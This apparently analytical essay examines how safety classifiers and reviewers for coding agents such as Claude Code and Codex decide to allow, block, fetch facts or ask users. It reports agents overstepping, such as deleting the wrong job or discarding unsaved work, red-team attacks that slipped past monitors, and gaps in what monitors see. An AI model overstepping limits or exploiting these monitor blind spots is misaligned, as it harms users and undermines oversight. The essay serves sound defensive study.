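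The second stage adds reasoning but no new facts, so it cannot distinguish Anna's session from Ben's if the filter could not. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined depended on whether the user had consented, so a fetch from the repository would not have corrected them. In some, the classifier had treated one earlier approval as permission for a similar action. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Asking the user might settle such cases, but it would interrupt them.

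### The sandbox as a screen

Codex screens actions mainly by where they take effect. The agent works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit those in permitted folders and run local commands. To act outside the sandbox, for example to reach a blocked website, it must request approval. With auto-review on, a separate agent rather than the user rules on the request.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and run without review. The other 720 go to the reviewer, which approves 713 and denies 7. After four of the denials the agent finds a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stops and asks the user, who therefore handles 3 requests instead of 720. OpenAI describes the figures as illustrative, and the proportions will vary with the task and the user's sandbox settings.

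By the same count, a five-second fetch for every action the reviewer received would add an hour of delay in total. Most of those fetches would confirm an approval. We can't tell from the count how many of the 713 approved actions should have been denied. In OpenAI's tests on synthetic cases of overstepping, the reviewer correctly denied 90.3%, so some harmful requests probably get through.

A sandbox limits L without anyone having to estimate p, but only for harm outside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* states that the reviewer considers only requests to cross the sandbox boundary. A command that overwrites uncommitted files in a permitted folder can run without crossing that boundary, in which case no judge sees the command or fetches facts about it.

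### Calculating once and storing the result

Estimating p, L, B and c afresh for every action also takes time, and for many kinds of action the answer hardly ever changes. A developer can instead do the calculation once for a whole class of actions and store the result as a rule. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes such a policy for network access within the company. Codex may reach expected destinations, may not reach unwanted ones, and needs approval for unfamiliar ones. These three cases correspond to the three regions set by the fetch thresholds.

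Claude Code stores several kinds of result:

- An allow rule lets a particular command, such as `npm test`, run without consulting the classifier.
- A deny rule blocks a command before the classifier sees it. The classifier also has its own list of things it must never approve, whatever the user says. By default this covers sending private data to outside parties.
- For some commands, the program always checks a particular fact. Before a command that would discard uncommitted work, such as `git reset --hard`, Claude Code now runs `git status` itself and tells the classifier whether it found any. Before a push, auto mode checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted.

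The last kind, which stores the decision to fetch and leaves the verdict open, suits the hard reset well. The classifier presumes that the command would discard uncommitted changes, so it blocks unless something shows otherwise. At a base rate of 2%, blocking is the better verdict without a fetch. Running `git status` usually takes about a second. The fetch in the worked example is worth that delay for any p between about 0.1% and 15%, so a precise estimate of p for each reset would rarely change the decision to look. When the estimate falls outside that range, an unnecessary check wastes only a second.

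Stored verdicts are riskier because one verdict has to fit every action that matches the rule. Anthropic notes in its guide to configuring auto mode that even a narrow allow rule can let through a destructive argument its author did not anticipate. An optional setting sends nearly all shell commands to the classifier regardless of the allow rules, but each command must then wait for a verdict. Broad rules are much riskier, since one that allows every `python` command allows almost anything a program can do. Auto mode suspends such rules, and OpenAI advises Codex users to write precise rules, such as one allowing `cargo test`.

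The loss from using a stored verdict depends on how much the actions in the class differ. Suppose that half of all hard resets come just after the user has asked to discard a failed experiment, with p at 0.05%, and that p is 3.95% for the other half. The average is still 2%, so a rule based on it would block them all, at a loss of 4.9 minutes each. A judge that can tell the halves apart would allow the first half at a loss of 0.25 minutes each and block the second at 4.8, for an average of 2.53. Calculating for each reset would therefore save up to 2.37 minutes per reset, but it would save nothing if both halves were on the same side of the threshold.

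A developer can also store the facts themselves. Auto mode's settings have an "environment" list where an organisation names the repositories, storage and internet domains it trusts, so the classifier doesn't have to find out each time whether a destination is internal. Anthropic attributes repeated denials for the same destination to this kind of missing context. Claude Code can draft the list by scanning the project's files and recent commands. One fetch can then serve thousands of later verdicts, if someone updates the list when the facts change.

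Storing a fact also keeps it from being lost. If a user tells the agent not to push until they have reviewed the work, the classifier blocks pushes for as long as that message is in the transcript. The message may disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation, but a deny rule remains in force. The November 2026 notes in Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) mention a related option in Codex, rules that require fresh human approval for chosen commands.

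### When no answer arrives

A fetch can fail because the network is down, a log is unavailable or the search takes too long. The judge then needs a default verdict. It also has to decide whether the failure is evidence about the action.

If fetches fail equally often for harmful and harmless actions, a failure leaves p unchanged, and the judge should give the verdict it would have given without the fetch. It should therefore block the reset, where p is 2%. Treating the failure as a report of danger would raise p to 16.2%, and the judge would still block. But this mistake can change the verdict when the judge would otherwise have allowed the action. At p = 0.5%, allowing has an expected loss of 2.5 minutes and blocking has one of 4.98. Treating the failure as a report of danger raises p to 4.6%, so the judge blocks, which adds an average of 2.5 minutes of loss.

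A failed fetch may be evidence of harm, though. Perhaps `git status` is slow in large, untidy repositories, which are also more likely to contain unsaved work. If the fetch fails twice as often when the reset is harmful, a failure doubles the odds of harm. At p = 0.5%, this is just enough to raise the probability of harm above the blocking threshold. Failures would be even stronger evidence if an attacker could cause delays.

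Both coding agents block an action by default when the judge gives no verdict, which engineers call failing closed. Codex's reviewer did so from its first version. The change that introduced it, *Add guardian approval MVP*, counts a timeout, a failed start or a malformed answer against approval. Claude Code also does not run an action if Anthropic's server returns no verdict on it.

Neither product treats a failure as proof of danger, however. After a denial, Codex instructs its agent not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround, but after a timeout it tells the agent that the timeout alone does not show that the action is unsafe. When a separate safety filter refuses the classifier's request, Claude Code tells the agent that nobody has judged the action unsafe, and it does not count the refusal toward the number of blocks that causes auto mode to pause.

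Blocking is easier to justify when the agent can soon try again. If a temporary block delays the agent by half a minute instead of 5 minutes, the threshold for blocking the reset falls from 0.99% to 0.1%, so the judge should block even many actions it would normally allow. This doesn't hold during a long outage, because every retry is blocked too. Claude Code limits the time wasted on retries by ending the agent's turn after ten responses in a row without a verdict, according to Anthropic's list of error messages.

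The fetch may also be a question to someone who is away. When an agent in auto mode proposes to delete a critical folder, such as the user's home directory, Claude Code asks the user in the terminal and starts a two-minute countdown. If nobody responds, it blocks the deletion and lets the agent continue with other work. After three unanswered questions, it stops asking and immediately blocks further deletions of this kind until the user sends a new message. The countdown limits the delay from each question, and the limit of three keeps the agent from waiting repeatedly when the user is probably absent.

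Frequent failures reduce the value of a fetch. If a fraction f of fetches fail for reasons unrelated to harm, the judge benefits only from the rest but spends time on all of them. For the reset, the net value of the one-minute fetch is 3.91(1 − f) − 1 minutes. It falls from 2.91 to 2.52 minutes if one fetch in ten fails, and to zero if about three in four do.

### Making the action reversible instead

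Instead of looking for the missing fact, the judge can sometimes make the action easy to undo. Before the reset, Claude Code or a similar program could save a snapshot of Ben's working files. If he wanted his edits, he would lose only the time it took to notice the problem and restore them. If that took 20 minutes, L would fall from 500 to 20.

At a base rate of 2%, the expected loss is now 0.4 minutes from allowing the reset and still 4.9 from blocking it, so the judge should allow it. The value of perfect information falls from 4.9 minutes to 0.4, so a one-minute fetch is no longer worthwhile. The imperfect fetch from the worked example would be worth nothing even if it took no time, because a report of danger raises p only to 16.2%, and the threshold for blocking has risen to 5/25, or 20%.

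The snapshot also takes time. With the one-minute fetch, the total expected loss was 1.99 minutes per proposal, so the snapshot is the better choice if it takes less than 1.59 minutes. It also preserves Ben's edits whether or not he wants them, and `git status` can't show whether he does.

The snapshot has to work, though. Git's `git stash` command can save uncommitted edits, but by default it leaves out untracked files, and a later `git stash drop` deletes the saved copy. If the snapshot fails one time in ten, the average loss from a miss rises from 20 minutes to 68, and perfect information is worth 1.36 minutes. The `git status` check would then be worth 0.80 minutes, still less than the minute it takes. Ben must also learn that the snapshot exists, since a copy he never finds does not reduce his loss.

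When delay is harmful, a reversible action can also give the judge time to check. On Choi and Kwon's server, the agent could suspend the suspicious process instead of killing it. That would stop the damage while the judge checks whether the process is the compression job. If it is, the job can probably resume.

Some actions have no such substitute, because a snapshot cannot recall an email or make a published password secret again. Anthropic graded real sessions for severity of harm on a ten-point scale, putting a fully reversible change to local files at 0 and the leak of a company's entire source code at 10. For actions near the top of that scale, L stays high whatever the judge saves beforehand, so the judge must either block them or find the missing fact before they run.

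## Reading the environment and the logs

Many of the facts a judge might be missing are already recorded in files on disk, a company database, a hosting service's settings or the session history. Some kinds of fact can be looked up more reliably than others, and how much a fact helps seems to depend on the form in which the judge receives it.

### Facts a machine can look up

Anthropic lists honest mistakes among the reasons an agent might do something dangerous. For example, the agent thinks a branch is its own when it isn't, or that a resource is only for testing when other people share it. A lookup can settle both questions. The table lists the main kinds of fact a judge can look up and how each lookup can go wrong. Errors in the third column lower sensitivity, and those in the fourth lower specificity.

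| Fact | Where to look | How the lookup can miss danger | How it can raise a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of the target | `git status`, a file listing | The user starts editing after the check | The user is happy to lose the changes |
| Ownership | A database or job scheduler | A colleague started the job from a shared account | The user started the job from another account |
| Visibility of a destination | The hosting service's settings | Outsiders have access to a private repository | The user means to publish the material |
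| Backups | A backup log or storage service | The copy is out of date or will not restore | A copy exists that the log does not cover |
| Origin of an identifier | Earlier tool results | The name is real but belongs to the wrong job | The user gave the name outside the session |

The record often contains only a proxy for the fact the judge needs. For example, `git status` shows whether uncommitted changes exist, but not whether the user would miss them. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 hard resets would destroy wanted work, as before, and that another 300 would discard changes the user is glad to lose. A fresh check catches all 20 and raises 300 false alarms. With the losses used so far, 500 minutes for a miss and 5 for a false alarm, the average loss is 1.5 minutes per reset, compared with 4.9 for blocking every reset. The check is worth 3.4 minutes per reset, even though 15 of every 16 warnings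 are wrong.

Stale records are more harmful here. If the judge relies on a check from ten minutes earlier, and 5 of the 20 developers have started editing since, it allows those five resets. The loss rises to 4 minutes per reset, and the value of the check falls to 0.9.

A missing log entry can cause a miss if it would have shown danger, or a false alarm if it would have shown safety. Auto mode's rule for `git commit --amend`, which replaces the latest commit, can produce both errors. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, the classifier normally blocks the command if the transcript shows no earlier commit, or if it shows a push since the latest one. The classifier therefore blocks a harmless command if the agent made the commit in a previous session, which the transcript doesn't include. It may also allow a harmful one if Ben pushed the commit from another terminal, because the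 transcript doesn't show that push.

When misses are much worse than false alarms, developers should prefer rules that require the record to show that an action is safe. For example, auto mode lets the agent delete the exact jobs it created earlier in the same session, so a gap in the record can only cause an unnecessary block.

Names are among the least reliable signs of what a system is. By default, auto mode treats any host with "prod" or "production" in its name as sensitive. That rule would miss a production server called `atlas` and flag a disposable copy called `prod-test`. Users can replace the rule with a list of the actual production servers, which prevents both errors as long as the list is up to date.

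### What no record contains

No lookup can show what the user meant. In one incident Anthropic describes, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched the cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The scheduler could have shown who owned that job, but not which job the user wanted to cancel if they had two running.

A machine can look up whether the user has given permission, if some system keeps a record of it. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, built a program that does this for customer-service agents in simulated shops, airlines and telecom companies. Before each tool call, it checks the company's database and a log of earlier events against a written policy. In tests with five language models, it stopped 1,702 calls. The database showed that 268 of these concerned something that did not belong to the customer. 338 calls, including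 some of those 268, would have changed something without the customer's confirmation. The program could detect that the confirmation was missing, but only the customer could give it. Many of the other calls were invalid, such as attempts to use tools on the customer's own device, and the program needed no missing fact to rule them out.

*Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) is a benchmark of 50 scenarios, each placing the same operation in four authorisation contexts. If only the permission differs, reading the operation's target will not help a judge tell the four contexts apart.

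### A fixed view

In the simplest design, the judge receives the same kinds of text for every action. In auto mode, for example, the classifier originally received user messages and tool calls. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, it now also receives CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the project, and Claude Code leaves out read-only steps such as file searches. The judge in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) receives more: the user's request, up to 20 earlier steps, the full proposed call, a description of the tool and notes on its effects. In both cases, the developer chooses what the judge receives before knowing which fact will matter.

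Showing the classifier more of the transcript does not always help. When Anthropic added the agent's messages and the tool results, the classifier did worse on the test set of real overstepping. Anthropic's explanation is that a shorter transcript is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing to influence the verdict. With tool calls alone, the classifier had the lowest miss rate of all, but it blocked things users had plainly asked for because it could no longer see their requests.

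By Good's theorem, the extra text could not have hurt an ideal reasoner, so the drop reflects how this model uses what it reads. It is hard to conclude more, because Anthropic doesn't report the size of the drop, and on a test set of 52 cases one changed verdict moves the miss rate by about two percentage points. Anthropic also describes adding the agent's messages and the tool results together, and the messages may account for the whole drop because they are the part most likely to contain excuses for a bad action. Most of the misses Anthropic examined depended on consent, so information about the state of the environment could have helped little on this test set.

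Other evidence suggests that long records are harder to judge, but it also has a confound. In *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security*, Wang and Gao (2026) had five models judge 5,219 completed agent sessions, with tool outputs included. They scored each judge by F1, which combines the share of flagged sessions that are unsafe with the share of unsafe sessions that the judge flags. JEV, a model that gives fixed-choice answers, was the best judge on average. Its score fell from 85.2 out of 100 on sessions of 5 to 8 steps to 57.5 on sessions of more than 16 steps. The runner-up, GLM-5.2, fell from 78.5 to 50.6.

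However, the long and short sessions come largely from different benchmarks. JEV scored 61.1 on MCPHunt, which supplies most of the sessions and has a median length of 12 steps, and 93.8 on ATBench500, where no session has more than six steps. MCPHunt tests whether sensitive data leaks from one service to another, which may be difficult to judge at any length. To measure the effect of length alone, researchers would have to add irrelevant steps to the same sessions.

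### Facts supplied by software

In the second design, the developer decides in advance which fact matters for which command, and ordinary software fetches it. Auto mode's `git status` check is an example. Claude Code also runs it before `rm -rf`, which deletes whole folders, and reports whether there is staged (marked by the user for the next commit), modified or untracked work. Some users configure Git to leave untracked files out of its status report. Claude Code overrides that setting; otherwise, the check would miss new files that `rm -rf` could delete.

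With this check, the classifier receives different text for Anna and Ben, but it should still allow Ben's reset if he has said he wants to discard his changes.

Auto mode's check on push destinations appears to be less direct. According to the configuration guide, the classifier treats a repository as private unless its host and name suggest otherwise, or unless something the classifier can read shows that it is public. That can include a message from the user but not the output of `gh repo view`, a command that displays a repository's details, because the classifier never receives it. If the visibility is unknown, the classifier doesn't block the push for that reason alone, but applies its other rules to the content. This avoids many false alarms but could let confidential code go to a public repository with an unremarkable name. The assumption doesn't affect secrets such as passwords, which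 are unacceptable even in a private repository.

Claude Code has two other ways to get a fact to the classifier without passing on raw output. If the agent proposes `rm -rf "$DIR"`, where the value of `DIR` came from an earlier command's output, the classifier blocks it because it can't tell what would be deleted. The agent can then propose the command again with the actual path written out, which the classifier can judge. The organisation running Claude Code can also attach its own note to a tool result through a setting called `classifierContext`. For the job "abc123", it could add that the name came from a query for the user's own jobs, but the developer has to foresee the need for that note.

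Sankar and colleagues rely entirely on supplied facts. Their program records the state of the database before each call, and code rather than a language model gives the verdict. If the program can't read a necessary fact, it blocks the call. To guard against outdated permission as well as outdated data, a customer's confirmation applies only to the exact proposal and the state of the data when the customer gave it, and the agent can use it only once.

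On the customer-service tasks, agents without the program made at least 33 calls that its policy forbids, while agents with it made none. When the program explained its refusals, agents completed 70.9% of tasks, compared with 72.7% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The count of zero violations is partly a matter of definition, because the program enforces the same policy that the researchers used to count them. The researchers also had a language model check for breaches of the full benchmark policy, which includes requirements they had not turned into code. It flagged 9.7% of sessions without the program and 6.5% with it. The model makes mistakes, but the result suggests that the developers' facts and rules left out a good deal of the policy.

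The guarantee that no forbidden call gets through also requires that the observations match the real state of the system and that every call with consequences go through the program. Even then, the developers must know what each tool can do. In attacks on agents from a second benchmark, 13% of the calls the program stopped used tools whose effects it could not model, such as general shell commands. A judge that blocked calls for this reason would be of little use for a coding agent, which uses the shell constantly.

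### The Apollo retest

The best evidence for supplying facts to a language model judge comes from tests by Apollo Research, a British company that evaluates AI systems for safety. Over two weeks, Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and recorded which ones auto mode's classifier missed. It shared one set of successful attacks with Anthropic and withheld another.

Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context about its environment, including repository visibility, Git state and data-handling rules. When Apollo repeated the test, the miss rate over both sets had fallen from 12% to 7%. The classifier also improved on the attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. It caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If this set had also started at a 12% miss rate, the rate would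 have dropped to about 7.8%.

The newly missed attacks may come from chance variation between runs, or the new context may sometimes have misled the classifier, but they are few compared with the gain. The lack of a false alarm rate for Anthropic's retest is a bigger problem. A judge can always catch more attacks by blocking more of everything, so without that rate we can't calculate what the change was worth. Anthropic also warns that the attacks were more malicious than anything the agent would do unprompted, so neither miss rate applies to ordinary use.

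### A judge that investigates

In the third design, the judge decides what to look up. According to OpenAI, Codex's reviewer can make read-only checks to gather missing context, "but it does so rarely". It also receives a compact transcript that includes the agent's visible messages and relevant tool outputs, neither of which auto mode's classifier receives.

Investigating rarely may be the right policy, since the transcript will often contain the deciding fact already and most requests seem to be routine. But a reviewer that failed to detect missing facts would also investigate rarely. Trębacz and colleagues report results only for the reviewer as a whole, so we can't tell what its checks contributed. OpenAI could find out by forcing a check in a sample of cases where the reviewer had ruled without one, and counting how many verdicts changed for the better.

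In *AGrail*, Luo, Dai and colleagues (2025) compared a judge that investigates with judges that don't. Their judge, also called AGrail, uses two copies of a language model. The first lists safety checks for the proposed action, starting from checks stored for similar actions. The second goes through the list and can either reason about each check or call a tool. In one example, a user asks to move a file, and the move would overwrite a file of the same name. AGrail calls a tool that looks for a file at the destination. Other tools inspect a user's permissions or the code of a web page.

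The test set includes "environment attacks", in which an action looks harmless but the state of the computer makes it harmful, as with Ben's reset. The table compares AGrail with the same two models prompted directly and with two older guardrails.

| Judge | Harmless actions blocked | Environment attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| AGrail with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.4% | 5% |
| AGrail with GPT-4o | 4.4% | 10% |
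| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted directly | 50.0% | 20% |
| GPT-4o, prompted directly | 47.6% | 15% |
| AgentMonitor with GPT-4o | 0% | 85% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 100% |

The judges without AGrail's tools behaved much as one would expect without the deciding fact. The directly prompted models stopped most attacks but also blocked about half of all harmless actions, while the older guardrails allowed every harmless action and nearly every attack. AGrail had low rates of both errors. Luo and colleagues also checked whether each judge had identified the actual danger, and AGrail did so much more often than the others.

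The attack rates are all multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 cases. If so, AGrail's lead over direct prompting is only three attacks with Claude and one with GPT-4o. The difference in false alarms is much larger, but AGrail also differs from the directly prompted models in its list of checks and its memory. On a separate set of web tasks, memory alone raised the accuracy of a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, from 67.9% to 84.1%. Luo and colleagues state that AGrail relies mainly on reasoning and calls tools only when necessary. Without a version of AGrail that has everything except the tools, we can't say how much the tools helped. The models are also about two years old, and newer ones might raise fewer false alarms when prompted directly.

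A guardrail can use tools without looking at the environment. In *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026), a model writes its own checking tools, but each tool takes only the text of the user's request and of the proposed action. If Anna and Ben worded their requests identically, such a tool would return the same answer for both. *guardscope* (2026) describes two other systems, GuardAgent and ShieldAgent, which turn safety requirements into code or rules and apply them to the record of the agent's actions. Such tools can make the judge's reasoning more reliable, but they do not fetch missing facts.

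### Chosen facts or raw text

Anthropic's auto mode classifier got worse when given the agent's messages and raw tool results, and better when given selected facts about the environment. A language model judge may therefore benefit from a few relevant facts but do worse with a mass of text. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the same tension. A monitor needs full context to decide, but too much information makes it slower, more expensive, worse at using a long input and more exposed to prompt injection.

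The two results fit that conclusion but don't establish it, because the tests differed in several other ways. The first test used real cases of overstepping, many of which depended on consent. The second used synthetic attacks, including attempts to send data out, where the destination can determine the correct ruling. Facts about the environment could therefore help more in the second test, regardless of their form. The raw text in the first test also came with the agent's own account of its actions, while the facts in the second came with new data-handling rules. Those rules are instructions rather than facts about a particular repository, and they might have produced much of the improvement on their own.

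An experiment could separate these explanations using matched pairs of sessions like Anna's and Ben's. The same classifier, with the same instructions, would judge each pair four times: with no information about uncommitted work, with one line stating whether there is any, with the full output of `git status`, and with that output among all the session's other tool results. If the classifier did as well with the full output alone as with the single line, but worse when the other results were added, the problem would be the amount of irrelevant text. If it did worse even with the full output alone, the single line would be sparing it part of the reasoning. The researchers would have to report both misses and false alarms, because the classifier could reduce either one just by blocking more or less often.

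Until someone runs such a test, supplying the judge with facts is the better choice for commands like the hard reset, where developers know in advance which fact matters and software can fetch it quickly. Developers cannot prepare a check for every command an agent might write. For the rest, a judge that can investigate has an advantage, as long as it notices when a fact is missing.

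## Asking the user

The judge has to ask the user when no file or log contains the missing fact, such as whether Ben wants to keep his edits. Ben's answer helps only if it reflects what he wants, and people who see many such questions tend to approve without reading.

### Intent and consent

Ben's intention exists before anyone asks about it, and his answer is evidence of it, just as the output of `git status` is evidence about his files. But his consent to the reset doesn't exist until he agrees, and his agreement makes the reset permissible.

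An approval gives consent, but it may not show what the user wants. If Ben clicks "approve" without reading the command, he has authorised the reset and still loses edits he wanted. A judge can accept the click if it only enforces permissions, but to prevent harm it must also consider how likely Ben was to refuse a reset that would destroy something he wanted. That likelihood is the sensitivity of the question, and the question's specificity is the chance that he approves a harmless reset.

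The judge must also recognise when it is missing the user's preference rather than knowledge of its own. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) has an agent rate its confidence in its next action separately from how much the request leaves open. For the second score, 0 means that the request specifies every detail, and 0.5 means that the user probably has an unstated preference on some choice. For example, an agent can be certain that a hard reset will match a branch to main and still not know whether the user wants to lose local edits.

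### Acting, asking or doing nothing

In 1999, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research applied expected utility to the choice between acting, asking the user and doing nothing in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. His program LookOut read the email on a user's screen and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It did nothing if the probability was low, asked the user if it was intermediate, and opened the calendar and filled in an appointment if it was high. Horvitz derived the two boundaries from the utility of each response when the user wants help and when they don't. The fetch thresholds have the same form, but a judge estimates the probability that an action is harmful rather than the probability that the user wants it.

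A later model deals with letting a person overrule a machine. In the game that Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe, a robot can carry out an action at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait while a human decides whether to switch it off. Let u be the action's utility to the human, with switching off counted as 0. The robot wants to maximise u but doesn't know its value. If it doesn't wait, the most it can expect is max(E[u], 0), where E[u] is the average of u over the robot's beliefs. A human who knows u lets the action go ahead only if u is positive, so waiting yields E[max(u, 0)]. The gain from deferring is

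E[max(u, 0)] − max(E[u], 0)

This gain is never negative, and is positive whenever the robot thinks u could have either sign. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the reasoning is the same as in the theorem that free information never has negative value. The robot learns from the human's decision whether the action is good or bad.

For the hard reset, blocking counts as 0, allowing a harmless reset saves 5 minutes, and allowing a harmful one loses 500 minutes. If the probability of harm is 2%, allowing the reset saves an expected 0.98 × 5 − 0.02 × 500 = −5.1 minutes, so a judge that can't ask should block. Users who knew what was at stake would allow only the harmless resets, saving an average of 0.98 × 5 = 4.9 minutes. Deferring to them therefore gains 4.9 minutes over blocking, which is the expected value of perfect information when the user supplies that information.

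The result requires the human's choice to depend on u. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if it doesn't, waiting is never better than the best alternative. For example, if users approved half of all resets at random, deferring to them would lose 2.55 minutes per reset compared with blocking. In the paper's own example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off.

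Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model a person who errs mainly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to arbitrary beliefs and arbitrary patterns of human error, on the grounds that the original assumptions about both are usually unrealistic. The robot in the original game has to abide by the human's choice, whereas a judge can treat the user's answer as evidence and block an action even after the user approves it, which protects the judge from careless answers.

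### Calculating the value of a question

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turned the calculation into a procedure that a language model can carry out during a task:

1. The model starts with a set of things the user might want and gives each a probability.
2. It works out the expected utility of each available action. The highest of these is the value of acting now.
3. For each question it could ask, the model predicts how a user with each possible intent would answer. The questions are yes-or-no or multiple choice, which keeps the number of answers small.
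4. For each possible answer, it re-estimates the probabilities as if the user had just given that answer, and finds the best action again.
5. It averages the value of the best action over the possible answers and subtracts the value of acting now. The difference is the value of the question.
6. It subtracts the cost of asking. If at least one question still has a positive value, the model asks the best one and starts again with the user's real answer. Otherwise it acts.

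The reset would involve two possible intents (Ben wants his edits or he doesn't), two actions (allow and block) and one question. The procedure gives the same result as the earlier table of 1,000 proposals, except that the judge asks the user instead of running `git status`.

Dong and colleagues tested the method on four tasks, using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model had to guess which of 100 animals was the answer, identify which of 15 diseases a patient had from a conversation with a doctor, predict which of three flights a user would prefer, and shop from requests with some details removed. A correct answer was worth 1 point in the animal game and 10 in the disease game. The alternatives were never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, asking when the model was unsure, and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. The method matched or beat the best alternative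 in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned only the alternatives.

The value-of-information method does better than the confidence threshold partly because it takes the stakes into account. With the same penalty per question, it kept asking about diseases for several rounds after the confidence threshold had ended the questioning, because a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as correctly identifying an animal.

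The method did worse when the penalty for each question was high. In the guessing games with Gemini, it beat the best rival by 0.34 points at a penalty of 0.01 per question and by 1.36 points at 0.05, but lost by 0.90 points at 0.10. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, while the best policy, never asking, scored 0. The method asks only when the expected gain exceeds the penalty, so with correct probabilities, asking would not have lowered its expected score. The loss therefore came from either bad luck or errors in the model's estimates.

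The method also needs someone to set the penalty for asking a question. Dong and colleagues used the same penalty for every question, which they call a first approximation. That approximation is poor for a safety judge if answering many questions makes the user careless.

Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, apply the same idea to the details of a tool call. An agent booking a restaurant, for example, needs a date, a time and a number of guests, but the user may have given only one of these. Their SAGE-Agent rates each question about such details by its expected value of perfect information, minus a penalty for redundancy. On ambiguous tasks, it achieved 7–39% higher coverage than strong alternatives while asking 1.5 to 2.7 times fewer questions. The method would not help directly with the reset, because `git reset --hard origin/main`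 is already a complete command and the missing fact is whether the user accepts its effect.

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* instead trains agents by rewarding questions that reduce uncertainty about the user's goal. It reports that agents complete more tasks with very few extra exchanges. This reward resembles the entropy rule, so it can also favour useless questions.

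### How people decide whether to ask

People also weigh uncertainty against possible losses, though not quite as the theory prescribes. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) predicted that people ask for clarification when they stand to lose a lot by acting without full information. They measured that loss as expected regret, which equals the expected value of perfect information.

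In the first experiment, 125 people chose replies to questions such as a customer's "What drinks do you have?" When the bar had many drinks, participants were more likely to ask what the customer wanted if the customer's taste was unclear. When there were few drinks, uncertainty led them to list everything instead. The theory predicts this, since giving a short list takes little effort and is useful whatever the customer wants.

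The second experiment is closer to a judge's decision. Another 118 people rated how likely they were to ask or to act after an instruction such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!", in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets. In some scenarios a mistake was trivial, such as opening the wrong cabinet, and in others it was serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Going from one option to two raised the rating for asking by about 20 points out of 100. A third option made no difference, and making the mistake serious instead of trivial added only about 4.5 points.

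Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that people make a rational trade-off. But the theory predicts that uncertainty should affect asking much more when mistakes are serious, and in the second experiment its effect was nearly the same (21 points versus 19) however serious a mistake would be. People seem to have asked mainly because they were unsure, regardless of the stakes. A judge that did the same would ask too often about trivial actions and too rarely about dangerous ones.

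This work studies assistants that carry out a task or people who follow an instruction, and none of it tests a safety judge. The user of a shopping assistant has reason to answer carefully, because the answer determines what the assistant buys. A safety judge mostly asks about actions that are fine, so the user nearly always gives the same reply and can easily learn to give it without reading the question.

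### StepSafe, a judge that can ask

*StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trained a judge to give one of three verdicts before each step of a task. Continue lets the step run, Ask pauses the task with a question to the user, and Stop blocks the step. For training, a language model marked three points in each unsafe session: the first step at which the risk is visible, the step that violates the policy, and the last step at which someone can still prevent the harm. These points determine the reward for each verdict.

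| Stage of the task | Continue | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No risk visible yet, or a safe task | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Risk visible, but no violation yet | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| The violating step, if the harm is preventable later | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Between the violation and the last preventable step | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| The last preventable step | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Asking scores best when there is something to ask about but nothing has gone wrong yet. The user may still be able to redirect the agent safely, whereas stopping could end a task that only needed a correction. The evidence against the action is stronger at the violating step, so an answer is less likely to change the verdict. Gu and colleagues reward only Stop at the last preventable step.

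Value of information explains why stopping should score higher than asking when harm is nearly certain, but not why asking should score as badly as continuing. Asking pauses the task, and the user can still prevent the harm as long as the step waits for an answer. Scoring asking that low makes sense if users often fail to answer or approve by reflex, or if the harm continues during the pause.

For Ben, the reset is both the violating step and the last preventable one, so asking at that point would score −1. Asking could score +1 only if an earlier step revealed the danger, for example a message in which the agent announces that it will discard everything that differs from main. The penalty for wrongly continuing is also the same whether the agent would overwrite a scratch file or a production database. A developer can shift the balance between continuing and stepping in, but only for all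 actions at once. When Gu and colleagues raised the reward for a correct Continue from 1 to 1.25, the judge left 84.3% of safe sessions alone instead of 80.0%, but failed to step in before the harm in 32.4% of unsafe sessions instead of 27.6%.

The table compares StepSafe with other judges on five benchmarks, which together contain 4,033 recorded sessions.

| Judge | Unsafe sessions with no intervention in time | Safe sessions left alone |
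|---|---|---|
| StepSafe, 4 billion parameters | 27.6% | 80.0% |
| StepSafe, 8 billion parameters | 21.7% | 74.8% |
| StepGuard, the best open-source rival overall | 32.7% | 78.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0% | 82.5% |

StepSafe is a clear improvement for a small open model, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which had no special training for the role, did better than both versions on both measures. The first column depends on a language model's judgement of when each harm could no longer be prevented.

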